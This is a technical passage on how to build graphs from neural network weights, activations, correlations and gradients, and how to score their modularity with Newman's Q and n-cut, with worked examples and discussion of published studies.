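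Absolute and squared weights both lose the sign. In a network whose activations are never negative, a positive weight can only raise the next neuron's activation, and a negative weight can only lower it. An analyst can build one graph from the positive weights and another from the negative ones. A group in the positive graph consists of neurons that excite one another, while a group in a graph of absolute or squared weights could also consist of neurons that suppress one another. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) uses signed, weighted graphs of this kind and notes that little earlier work has used them to study how a task's difficulty affects the weights.

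In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, which the analyst has to reduce to one number. Filan and colleagues use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. An alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, which is higher for a grid with a few large entries than for one with many small entries and the same L1 norm. For example, a grid with a single nonzero entry of 0.9 and a grid with nine entries of 0.1 both have an L1 norm of 0.9, but their L2 norms are 0.9 and 0.3. Filan and colleagues tried both norms and found essentially similar results, so this choice probably matters less than the others, at least for their networks.

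If a network uses batch normalization, its weights need to be corrected before they go into the graph. Batch normalization subtracts the average from each channel's output, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies the result by a learned factor γ. If all the weights feeding a channel doubled, the standard deviation would double too and the network would behave as before, so the raw weights are a poor measure of connection strength. Filan and colleagues divide the weights by the running standard deviation and multiply them by γ. The standard deviation comes from the training images, so even this weight graph depends slightly on data.

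Skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, are harder to handle. Filan and colleagues analysed three ResNets, a family of image networks built around skip connections, but give no rule for turning these connections into edges. An analyst could ignore them, although the network depends on them heavily. Giving them a weight of 1 favours groups that run through the depth of the network, because a plain skip connection copies each channel to the channel in the same position later on. In the running example with e = 1, the weights do not distinguish the columns, and Q is 0. Adding a skip connection around every layer puts 12 more edges inside the columns. The columns then contain 36 of the 60 units of weight, so Q rises to 36/60 − 1/2 = 0.1.

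### Different weights for the same function

The main objection to weight graphs is that networks with different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 therefore multiplies its activation by 10. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network's output is the same for every input even though the graph has changed.

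Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in a left and a right column. Connections within a column have weight 1 and connections between columns have weight 0.5. Each column has a weight of 2 inside it, and a weight of 2 runs between the columns, so each column's volume is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Then

Q = 1 − 2/6 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.167,

n-cut = 2/6 + 2/6 = 0.667.

Now rescale the left hidden neuron. Its incoming weights become 10 and 5, and its outgoing weights become 0.1 and 0.05. The left column has a weight of 10.1 inside it, the right column still has 2, and the weight between them is 5 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 6.05. The volumes are 2 × 10.1 + 6.05 = 26.25 and 2 × 2 + 6.05 = 10.05, which add up to 36.3, so the volume shares are 0.723 and 0.277. Then

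Q = 1 − 12.1/36.3 − (0.723² + 0.277²) = 0.067,

n-cut = 6.05/26.25 + 6.05/10.05 = 0.832.

Exactly a third of the edge weight runs between the columns in both versions. The scores get worse only because one column now has much more volume than the other.

Rescaling can also change which partition is best. Suppose one group contains both inputs and the left hidden neuron, and the other contains the remaining three neurons. This partition scores no better than chance in the original network, but in the rescaled network it scores higher than the partition into columns.

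| Partition | Q before | Q after | n-cut before | n-cut after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column and right column | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.832 |
| Inputs with left hidden neuron, and the rest | 0 | 0.132 | 1 | 0.407 |

An algorithm that searches for the best partition would therefore rank the columns above this second partition in one network and below it in the other, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

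Ordinary training does not reward rescaling one neuron by a factor of ten, so most published scores are probably not this far off. The risk is greater when training directly rewards a good score. Filan and colleagues expected their eigenvalue penalty to produce such rescalings, because weights close to zero are easy to cut. They noted that this would not make a network more modular in any real sense. After every training step, they therefore rescaled each hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

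This remedy doesn't affect accuracy, because the network still computes the same function. In the example, it gives the original and the rescaled network the same graph, with a Q of 0.167 for the columns. But the rule is a convention. An analyst could fix the length of the outgoing weights instead, or use the sum of absolute values as the length, and a less symmetrical network would then get a different score. The rule also works from the first layer to the last, so it moves all differences in scale towards the output. And because the length includes the bias, a large bias makes a neuron's incoming edges lighter and its outgoing edges heavier, although biases have no edges in the graph.

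Regularization can set the scale of a neuron's weights during training. Let A be the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and B the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Scaling the neuron by c changes its L2 penalty to c²A + B/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. For the rescaled neuron above, A = 125 and B = 0.0125, and the L2 penalty is smallest when both are brought back to 1.25. An L1 penalty balances the sums of absolute values instead, while training without a penalty imposes no such balance. Part of the difference between the scores of networks trained with different penalties may therefore come from how each penalty scales the neurons. Normalizing all the networks in the same way before scoring them would remove this part.

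Some ways of defining edge weights are unaffected by rescaling. One is to multiply the weights along each path through a hidden neuron. The path from the left input to the left output through the left hidden neuron has a strength of 1 both before the rescaling (1 × 1) and after it (10 × 0.1). But a graph of such paths joins only the neurons at their ends, so the hidden neuron is no longer a node. Another way is to multiply each outgoing weight by the neuron's typical activation. Rescaling changes these by factors that cancel, but measuring the activation requires data.

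### Thresholds

Many analysts drop all edges below some threshold, either to remove noise or to make a large graph manageable. Unlike pruning, this does not change the network, which still uses the dropped connections, and together they may matter a great deal. If e = 0.9 in the running example, a threshold of 0.95 separates the columns completely, although 47 per cent of the edge weight runs between them. A fixed threshold also makes the rescaling problem worse, since rescaling a neuron can move its edges across the threshold.

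Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, had to choose a threshold when they looked for modules in a language model they had designed to resemble a brain. The version they analysed has 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons. Its neurons are connected through two matrices, E and D, rather than by single weights. E compresses the activity of all the neurons into 256 numbers, and D expands these numbers back into signals for the neurons. The product DE has an entry for every ordered pair of neurons, which gives the strength of the connection from one to the other.

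Most entries of this product are probably noise. Only 256 numbers link tens of thousands of neurons, so the connections cannot all vary independently, and unrelated neurons get small accidental connections. Kosowski and colleagues argue that the real connections should stand out as unusually large positive entries. They therefore kept only the entries above a threshold β and computed the modularity of the resulting graph for a range of β.

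They report results for one block of the matrix, covering the connections among 8,192 neurons, with about 67 million entries. They judged that the large entries began to dominate the noise at β = 1.2. This threshold leaves 46,820 edges, or 0.07 per cent of the entries. Modularity increased as they lowered the threshold further, reached a maximum near β = 1.0, and remained almost constant until the graph had well over a million edges. Over the same range, the modularity of random graphs and of random matrix products of the same kind quickly fell to zero.

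Modularity stays positive while the number of edges grows more than twentyfold, so the finding doesn't depend on a carefully chosen threshold. The comparison with random matrix products shows that compression through a few numbers does not produce the modularity by itself. The exact height of the peak is less meaningful, because at β = 1.0 the graph includes entries from the range where, by the paper's estimate, noise still dominates.

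Kosowski and colleagues trained five models and divided each model's matrix into 16 blocks, of which 12 had the expected distribution of entries. They chose the block described above as representative, so their threshold analysis does not show how much modularity varies between blocks or models. The main graph contains only positive entries. A similar graph of the negative entries was also highly modular, but they found it hard to separate negative connections from a general negative bias and did not pursue the blocks that seemed mostly inhibitory. At β = 1.2 they also observed a dense core with a sparse periphery. They consider this consistent with modularity, although a single core with a periphery differs from several separate groups.

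### Relational graphs

A relational graph has far fewer nodes, because each node represents the neurons in the same position in every layer. An edge between nodes i and j means that neuron i in one layer can send its activation to neuron j in the next, and vice versa. Each layer is then one round in which the nodes exchange messages with their neighbours:

x_i(r + 1) = f( Σ_j w_ij(r) x_j(r) ), for all j in the neighbourhood of i.

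The neighbourhood of i includes i, so a node does not lose its own value from one round to the next. The weights differ from round to round but the edges stay the same, so all the layers must have the same width. The researcher chooses the edges before training.

A relational graph can represent the column partition of the running example but not the depth partition, because each node spans all the layers. If we add up the learned weights across layers for each pair of positions, the column partition has the same Q as in the full weight graph. But researchers usually compute Q from the wiring, counting each permitted connection once. The running example permits all connections, so the wiring has a Q of 0 for every e above zero, even when the learned weights clearly separate the columns.

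*Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (Arya and Lee, 2026, revised from a 2025 study) tests whether modular wiring helps a network learn. Arya and Lee built relational graphs of 128 nodes, divided them into up to eight equal communities, and turned them into five-layer MLPs that classified small colour photographs. They set modularity with the mixing parameter μ, the share of a node's edges that lead to other communities. Since μ is the average leaving rate, the conversion formula gives Q ≈ 1 − μ − 1/c for c equal communities. They prefer to report μ and c separately because Q values are not comparable between graphs with different numbers of communities.

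The fully connected network misclassified about 33.3 per cent of the images. Networks with randomly wired communities improved on it by 2.8 per cent on average, and the best by 5.3 per cent. But error fell steadily as μ rose and the communities weakened, with a rank correlation of −0.91 for this type of wiring with eight communities. The best networks had a Q near or below zero. Changing μ moved edges around without changing their expected number, so a difference in the number of weights does not explain the trend. The results are therefore better evidence for sparse wiring than for modular wiring, even though Arya and Lee emphasize the benefits of communities. The advantage over the fully connected network disappeared in eight-layer networks, where all the configurations with communities that they tested did worse.

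The researchers imposed the modularity in this experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether training produces modules, because a network with modular wiring can still learn large weights on the few edges between its communities. An analyst would have to build a weight graph of the trained network to find out.

### Transformers and the residual stream

Edges between adjacent layers are enough for an MLP, but not for a transformer. For each position in the text, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through all its layers. In the smallest GPT-2, this list has 768 numbers. Every head and neuron reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so a head in the tenth layer can directly read what a head in the first layer wrote. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 1,584 pairs of heads in adjacent layers, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

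There is also no single weight between two heads. The earlier head has a matrix W that determines which directions of the stream it writes to, and the later head has a matrix R that determines which directions it reads from. Wang measures how well they match with the coupling coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. A later head reads the stream in three ways: to determine what it is looking for, to find positions that match, and to collect the information it will pass on. Each pair of heads therefore has three candidate edges, which is why there are 28,512 in total.

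Multiplying R or W by a constant does not change C, so this graph avoids the rescaling objection. However, C does not measure strength, so a head that writes weakly to the stream can get the same edge weight as one that writes strongly in the same directions, although the second probably affects later heads more.

Wang kept one of these couplings as an edge only if it was exceptionally strong compared with others of the same type at the same distance in layers. The procedure limited the expected share of false positives to 5 per cent and left 1,051 edges. Comparing the couplings with heads that write and read in random directions, for which C² would average 1/768, proved a poor standard because 47 per cent of the couplings were significantly above that average.

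The graph depends on the baseline for the couplings. Compared with random directions, the couplings above chance are concentrated among heads in layers 2 to 6 that write to the next one to three layers. If each coupling is instead compared only with others spanning the same number of layers, the typical edge spans five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. A single threshold for all distances might well have produced groups that cover fewer layers.

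Wang divided the graph with the Louvain method, which searches for a partition with high Q by moving nodes between groups and merging groups. It found five communities with a Q of 0.283, just below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.3. Each community spanned at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. When Wang held the outputs of these 30 heads at their average values, the model lost 94.7 per cent of its ability to copy repeated random sequences. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Doing it to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent, so other heads in the community also contributed to copying. A partition with a modest Q can therefore include a group that matters a great deal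 for a specific ability. Wang did not test the other four communities.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) computes modularity for two graphs of each model's attention heads, one built from a score for how heads compose and the other from a score for how they preserve information. The same heads can therefore have two different modularity values.

Wang's graph shows which heads and neurons could communicate but, as Wang stresses, not which of them do so on a given text. For neurons, some evidence suggests that the strongest connections are used. Pairs with a C of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 between their activations on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead joins two neurons if the same prompts depend on both, whether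 or not their weights align.

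## Building the graph from activations or gradients

An analyst has to run a network on data to find out which connections it uses on real inputs. There are three ways to build a graph from the results. An activation-weighted graph keeps the network's connections and weights them by activation. A correlation graph links neurons whose activations are correlated, whether or not the network connects them. A gradient-based graph links neurons if small changes in the input affect them in the same way, or if they affect the output in the same way.

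| Edge between two neurons | Question | Can join neurons that have no connection | Unchanged by rescaling a ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × sender's activity or spread | Which connections carry signals? | No | Outgoing edges only |
| Weight × sender's spread ÷ receiver's spread | How much of the receiver's variation comes through this connection? | No | Yes |
| Squared correlation | Which neurons respond alike? | Yes | Yes |
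| Similar sensitivity to the input | Which neurons react to the same changes? | Yes | Only if normalized |
| Similar effect on the output | Which neurons do the same thing to the answer? | Yes | Only if normalized |

### Activation-weighted edges

For a single input, the edge from neuron i to neuron j has weight |w_ij a_i|, the size of the signal from i to j. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, contrast this activation graph with the weight graph, which they call the static graph. Each input produces its own activation graph. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on an input has no outgoing edges in that input's graph, however large its weights are.

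An analyst who wants one graph for a whole dataset can multiply each weight by the standard deviation σ_i of the sending neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, its standard deviation is zero, so its edges get zero weight. Averaging the per-input edges would give that neuron heavy edges, even though it works like an extra bias and carries no information about the input.

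The product |w_ij| σ_i solves only half of the rescaling problem. Rescaling ReLU neuron i by a factor c leaves its outgoing edges unchanged, because σ_i grows by c while the outgoing weights shrink by c. But an incoming edge from neuron k becomes c|w_ki| σ_k, which is c times heavier. Dividing by the receiver's standard deviation as well gives

edge_ij = |w_ij| σ_i / σ_j.

The incoming edge is now c|w_ki| σ_k / (cσ_i) = |w_ki| σ_k / σ_i, and the outgoing edge is (|w_ij|/c) × cσ_i / σ_j = |w_ij| σ_i / σ_j. The factor c cancels in both, so the original and rescaled networks of the previous section get the same graph. If σ_j is measured before the activation function, the edge is the number of standard deviations by which the receiver's total input changes when the sender's activation changes by one standard deviation.

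Dead neurons are a problem for this formula, as they are for the eigengap. It divides by zero for a dead neuron and greatly magnifies the incoming edges of a nearly dead one.

The difference between the two kinds of graph also helps explain why training penalties have different effects. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared edges in a weight graph. The activity-dependent penalty of Qian and colleagues, in the version with squared activations, is the sum of the squared edges in an activation-weighted graph. They show that adding constant-size noise to a hidden layer amounts to an L2 penalty on its outgoing weights, and that this penalty stays the same when a rotation mixes separate signals across neurons. The penalty therefore does not discourage mixing, which fits their finding that constant-size noise did not produce modules.

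### Connections that carry no signal

In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, some pixels near the corners are black, with value zero, in every training image. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so a weight from one of these pixels keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The weight graph still includes the edge at full weight, although no signal passed along it during training.

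Such edges can change the score. With e = 0.2, 24 of the running example's 28.8 units of edge weight are inside the columns, and the column partition has a Q of 0.33. Suppose the first layer also has four always-black pixels, two in each column, each connected to all four neurons of the second layer with a weight of 0.6. These 16 new edges add 4.8 units inside the columns and 4.8 between them. The columns now contain 28.8 of 38.4 units, and Q falls to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. In an activation-weighted graph, the new edges have a weight of zero and don't affect Q.

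If 60 of the 784 pixels were always black, an MLP with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer would have 60 × 256 = 15,360 edges that never carry a signal. An L2 penalty would shrink their weights, and pruning would delete many of these edges if their weights were small. Part of the improvement in a weight graph's score after regularization or pruning could therefore come from shrinking or removing unused edges. Comparing the score with that of an activation-weighted graph would show how large this part is.

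### Correlation edges

The Pearson correlation of two neurons measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely their activations follow a straight line across inputs. The Spearman correlation applies the same measure to the ranks of the activations, so a few extreme values influence it less. Analysts often square the result. Hod and colleagues, who built both weight and correlation graphs, squared rank correlations for the latter.

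As with weights, squaring the correlations makes strong edges count for more and removes the sign. Two neurons with a correlation of -1 get an edge of 1 and will probably be grouped together. This is reasonable if the analyst wants groups of neurons that carry the same information, but not if she wants groups of neurons that are active together. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review of methods from neuroscience, finance and other fields, notes that negative correlations can help find groups, because ideally they run between groups rather than within them.

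There is an exact relation between correlation edges and activation-weighted ones. Let z_j be the total input to neuron j before its activation function, with standard deviation σ_j, and let ρ_ik be the correlation between senders i and k. Then the correlation between a_i and z_j is

r_ij = Σ_k (w_kj σ_k / σ_j) ρ_ik.

If the senders are uncorrelated, only the term for k = i remains, and the correlation equals the activation-weighted edge with its sign restored. Otherwise, the sum also includes the influence of every other sender that correlates with i. Neuron i can then correlate strongly with j even if w_ij is zero.

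### Modules that come from the data

An example network has four separate channels. Each has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, joined by weights of 1, and passes its signal on unchanged. The first two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, as do the last two, and the two pairs are unrelated. The table compares two partitions of the twelve nodes.

| Graph | Q for four channels | Q for two pairs of channels |
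|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Squared correlations | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The weight graph splits best into four groups and the correlation graph into two. The two-group split describes the data correctly, but the network has no connections that match it. If an analyst removed one channel of a pair, the other would work as before.

Conversely, two neurons can have identical edges in the weight graph even though their total inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose both neurons read the same two inputs, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and −1. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the neurons' total inputs is zero.

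Partial correlation removes some of the indirect effects. It is the correlation between two nodes after linear regression has removed the influence of all the others. For example, if A and B correlate at 0.9, B and C correlate at 0.9, and A and C are linked only through B, then A and C have a correlation of 0.81 but a partial correlation of 0. *Introduction to correlation networks* notes that in some brain studies, partial correlations resembled the physical wiring more closely than ordinary correlations did.

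According to the same review, partial correlations are noisier, and computing them directly requires at least as many samples as nodes. This is a serious limit for brain scans but a smaller one for artificial networks, since an analyst can usually run thousands more images. Redundancy is a bigger problem for artificial networks. If ten neurons all correlate with one another at 0.9, the partial correlation of any two, controlling for the other eight, is 0.9/(1 + 8 × 0.9) = 0.11. The strongest group in the correlation graph may then be hard to see in the partial correlation graph, because the other neurons in the group already account for most of what any two share.

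### Null models for correlation matrices

Newman's Q compares each edge with an expected weight, d_i d_j / T. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what this weight means when the edges are correlations. Let S be the sum of all the signals after scaling each to a standard deviation of 1. The expected weight between i and j is then the correlation of i with S multiplied by the correlation of j with S. But if all the signals were independent, the expected correlation between any two would be zero, and Q's usual null model can't produce that zero for groups of correlated signals.

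They illustrate the bias with 1,000 signals in eight groups, with a correlation of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups. The expected correlation between a signal in group A and one in group B is then n_A n_B / Σ n², where n is the size of a group. With eight groups of 125, it is 0.125 for every pair, which causes no bias. With groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 246 and 502, it is 0.75 inside the largest group, 0.37 between the two largest, and almost zero inside the smallest. The actual correlation therefore exceeds the expected one by only 0.25 for pairs inside the largest group, compared with almost 1 for pairs inside the smallest.

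The true groups still give the highest Q in this ideal case, since the surplus is positive within every group and negative between groups. The bias matters when groups overlap. Suppose the two largest groups have a correlation of x with each other. Merging them improves Q only if x exceeds the expected value, which itself rises with x:

x > (502 + 246x)(246 + 502x) / (334,360 + 246,984x).

The solution is x > 0.92. For the two smallest groups, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.0001. Maximizing Q would therefore keep two large groups apart at a correlation of 0.9 but merge two small ones at a negligible correlation.

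MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose three replacements. The simplest sets the expected correlation between different signals to zero. The second allows for the accidental correlations that appear in a finite sample. If N independent signals have L samples each, where both numbers are large and L exceeds N, then by random matrix theory the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is about (1 + √(N/L))². For a layer of 256 neurons and 10,000 images, this limit is 1.16² ≈ 1.35. The part of the correlation matrix with eigenvalues up to the limit is treated as noise and included in the null model.

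The third replacement also includes the largest eigenvalue, if it reflects a trend common to all signals. In their data on 445 American stocks, the largest eigenvalue was about 175, far above the noise limit of about 2, because most stocks rise and fall with the market. Neurons might share a similar trend if, for example, images with more ink excite most of a layer. MacMahon and Garlaschelli caution that their versions of Q typically give much lower values than the usual one, even for clear groups, so the rule of thumb of 0.3 to 0.7 does not apply.

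The choice among these null models can decide whether a correlation matrix counts as modular. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several of them on five empirical correlation matrices. With the third null model, the highest Q was not statistically significant for any of the matrices. The study also tested a null model with the same expected correlation for all pairs, and found significant groups even in artificial matrices that preserved only each node's total correlation. A positive result with this null model is therefore weak evidence of modules.

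Analysts of neural networks usually take the absolute or squared values of correlations, which gives even independent neurons a positive expected edge weight. With 10,000 images, their expected absolute correlation is about 0.8/√10,000 = 0.008. The null models above are for signed correlations, so an analyst who drops the signs needs a different one. She can estimate it by shuffling each neuron's activations separately across images, which removes the correlations but keeps each neuron's own distribution.

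### Gradient-based edges

A gradient says how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used gradients to separate two meanings of the statement that two neurons have the same function. They call a similarity measure upstream if it depends on how the input drives the neurons, and downstream if it depends on how the neurons affect the output. They defined two of each, averaging over images and taking the absolute value at the end:

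- Covariance (upstream): the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their mean activations.
- Input sensitivity (upstream): the average of Σ_p (∂a_i/∂x_p)(∂a_j/∂x_p), where x_p is pixel p.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): the average of Σ_o (∂y_o/∂a_i)(∂y_o/∂a_j), where y_o is output o.
- Loss Hessian (downstream): the average of ∂²L/∂a_i∂a_j, where L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

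The mixed second derivative of the loss, ∂²L/∂a_1∂a_2, measures how much the effect of one neuron's activation on the loss depends on the other's. If L = (a_1 + a_2 − t)², it is 2, because the activations have to sum to the target t and the best value of each depends on the other. If each neuron has its own target, as in L = (a_1 − t_1)² + (a_2 − t_2)², it is 0.

Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity of i and j by the square root of the product of their self-similarities. For covariance, this gives the absolute Pearson correlation. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor c multiplies its upstream similarities by c and divides its downstream ones by c, and normalization cancels c in both cases.

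Two small networks show how far upstream and downstream similarity can differ. In the first, two neurons read unrelated inputs and add their activations to the same output. Their upstream similarity is 0 and their normalized downstream similarity is 1. In the second, two neurons read the same input but feed separate outputs, and the values are reversed.

Measures on the same side are partly related by definition. For neurons that respond linearly, covariance and input sensitivity differ only because pixels correlate and vary by different amounts. Input sensitivity also counts pixels that are always black, a fault it shares with the weight graph, because the gradient depends on the weight and not on whether the pixel ever lights up. On the downstream side, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its hidden activations, so the output's second derivatives with respect to those activations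 are zero almost everywhere. With a squared-error loss summed over the outputs, the Hessian similarity is therefore exactly twice the output sensitivity.

### How far upstream and downstream clusters agree

Lange and colleagues compared the eight measures on MLPs that classified MNIST digits, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings: nine strengths of L2 penalty, seven of L1 penalty and fourteen dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.7. They discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80 per cent, which left 249, and used 500 untrained networks for reference. They computed similarities on test images, clustered each hidden layer separately, and searched for the partition with the highest Q.

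Before the experiment, they predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, that L2 would have little effect, that L1 would raise Q, and that the eight measures would broadly agree. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. L2 also raised Q, and L1 had a surprisingly weak effect.

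The number of clusters barely changed with dropout, so the higher Q came from a sharper contrast between clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. They say this has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module. Their explanation may also apply to the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues, where dropout lowered the n-cut. If so, some of the improvement in both studies comes from neurons duplicating each other rather than from groups of neurons performing different functions.

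The comparison between clusterings used an index that is near 0 when two partitions are unrelated and near 1 when one largely predicts the other. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. Neurons that responded to similar inputs mostly did not have similar effects on the output.

The downstream measures agreed with one another about as well in untrained networks as in trained ones, as expected if their agreement comes largely from the formulas. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training, and only with enough regularization. Penalties that shrink the weights of always-black pixels could contribute to this, but they can't fully explain it, because agreement also rose with dropout. Training slightly increased agreement between the two families. With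 a strong L1 penalty they agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures were not normalized.

The gap is the study's most important result for anyone choosing a graph, because it appeared in the same layers of the same networks. A correlation graph cannot replace a graph of effects on the output. However, the evidence is limited because the networks were small, and Lange and colleagues doubt whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution. On a task with clearly separate parts, neurons that respond to the same part might also affect the same output, and the two families could agree much better. They also used Q's standard null model, which they acknowledge may not suit graphs of functional similarity.

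### Correlation Q and weight Q in the same networks

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) computed Q separately from correlations and from weights in the same recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. Before training, they divided each network's neurons into two halves. During training, they penalized the mutual information between the halves, which is how much the activity of one half reveals about the other, and used a second network to estimate it.

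In the first task, networks of 40 neurons had to remember two independent on-off values. In the second, networks of 100 neurons had to separate the sum of two chaotic signals. Each setting had 20 runs. The weight graph used the absolute recurrent weights, adding the two directions, and the correlation graph used absolute correlations. Tomoda and colleagues calculated Q for the two preset halves instead of searching for the best partition. For two groups of equal volume, Q + 0.5 is the share of edge weight inside the groups. The table gives this share in brackets.

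| Task and training | Correlation Q | Weight Q |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with the information penalty | 0.299 (80%) | 0.114 (61%) |
| Memory, without it | −0.016 (48%) | not given |
| Separation, with the information penalty | 0.375 (88%) | 0.088 (59%) |
| Separation, with the information penalty but no L2 | 0.380 (88%) | 0.013 (51%) |
| Separation, without the information penalty | not given | −0.005 (50%) |

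The information penalty raised both kinds of Q. Without it, the weight Q was −0.005, which is what evenly spread weights would give, because each of the 100 neurons has 49 partners in its own half and 50 in the other (49/99 − 1/2 = −0.005). Those networks could still have had modules, since nothing would have made them match the preset halves. With the penalty, a search for the best partition of the correlation graph in the separation task recovered the halves almost perfectly.

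The two scores did not always change together. Removing the L2 penalty cut weight Q from 0.088 to 0.013 but left correlation Q unchanged. L2 presumably shrank between-half connections that the network no longer needed. This is compatible with the argument that L2 alone does not favour separate channels, since here the information penalty had already separated the activity.

In the memory task, 10 of the 20 runs had a weight Q below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues describe these as runs where functional specialization appeared without structural modules. But in the example they show, one half of the network performed nearly all of the task, while the other had lost most of its connections and its neurons did not correlate with one another. The halves shared little information because the second was mostly producing noise, so that run is better described as a failure to divide the task than as functional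 modularity without structure.

Correlation Q also rose earlier in training than weight Q, within the first 300 of 1,000 steps in the memory task. Tomoda and colleagues infer that functional specialization comes first and probably drives the structural change. The timing is only weak evidence for this, because the penalty acts directly on activity, which should therefore respond first, and because the memory result comes only from the ten runs in which weight modules eventually formed. Changes in the weights must also have caused any change in the correlations, even if they were too small or scattered to raise weight Q.

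Correlations include indirect effects, so a modest imbalance in the weights can produce a strong division in the activity. Q can therefore be higher for the correlation graph than for the weight graph without the network being more modular in function than in structure. Because the two values come from different kinds of edges, the difference between them is hard to interpret without a baseline for each.

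### How the dataset affects the result

Changing the mix of images can change a correlation graph even if the network stays the same. Suppose two neurons have an average activation of 2 on images of zeros and 0 on all other digits, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them depends on the share p of zeros:

ρ = 4p(1 − p) / (4p(1 − p) + 1).

The correlation is 0.5 if half the images show the digit 0, 0.26 if a tenth do, and 0 if all of them do. Squaring it gives edge weights of 0.25, 0.07 and 0. A group of such neurons could therefore look like a module on a balanced set of digits but not on images of a single digit.

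Lange and colleagues found signs of a similar dependence. Their networks had between two and six clusters per layer, and training had little effect on the number. They suggest this number reflects MNIST more than anything the networks learned. This is plausible because even random weights pass on correlations between pixels. However, they used only one dataset and one architecture. Repeating the analysis on images with uncorrelated pixels would show how many of the clusters come from the data.

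Activation-weighted graphs also depend on the data, and Yeh and Yang use this to detect inputs that differ from the training data. They work with Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over weights. For each input, they draw several sets of weights and measure how much a summary of the activation graph varies between them. If this variation has a different distribution on new inputs, the inputs have probably changed. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution can shift by at most a constant times the shift in the inputs. The constant depends on the network and may be large, so a small change in the data does not guarantee a small change in the graph. In an extreme case, pixels that were black in every training image are not black in new ones, so the graph gains edges that previously had zero weight, and these edges depend on network weights that training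 never adjusted.

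## Layered networks and the connections a score expects

The usual null model for Newman's Q, d_i d_j / T, gives every pair of nodes some expected weight. This is reasonable for a network of friends, in which anyone could know anyone else. In an MLP, however, a neuron can connect only to neurons in adjacent layers. A partition can therefore get a high Q just by grouping adjacent layers together, even if training has produced no modules.

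In the running example, the four layers have 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the volume. Under the null model, the expected share of edge weight within a layer is the square of its volume share, and the expected share between two layers is twice the product of their volume shares. Adding these up gives the following totals.

| Pairs of neurons | Expected share of edge weight | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
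| In the same layer | 10/36 | 0 |
| In adjacent layers | 16/36 | 36/36 |
| In layers further apart | 10/36 | 0 |

Fifty-six per cent of the expected weight (20/36) falls on pairs that cannot connect in this architecture. In a network of 13 equally wide layers with equal weights, the figure is 85 per cent.

### How a split by depth scores well

The depth partition, which separates the first two layers from the last two, cuts one of the three sets of connections, so two thirds of the edge weight stays inside the groups. Each group has half of the volume, which gives

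Q = 2/3 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.167.

The result does not depend on e, because all three sets of connections have the same proportion of strong to weak edges. The column partition scores 1/(1 + e) − 1/2, which falls below 0.167 once e exceeds 0.5. With e = 0.6, connections within a column are still considerably stronger than those between columns, but the column partition scores only 0.125. An algorithm that maximizes Q would then rank the depth partition higher.

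The depth partition has a positive score because the null model assigns weight to connections that skip layers, which cannot exist. The null model places 18/36 of the weight between the two groups, with 8/36 between the second and third layers and 10/36 between layers further apart. The actual weight between the groups is 12/36, all of it between the second and third layers. That is more than the null model places between those two layers, but less than it places between the groups.

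The problem gets worse in deeper networks. Suppose a network has D sets of connections of equal total weight, and we divide it into k blocks of consecutive layers with roughly equal volumes. This cuts k − 1 of the sets, so

Q ≈ 1 − (k − 1)/D − 1/k,

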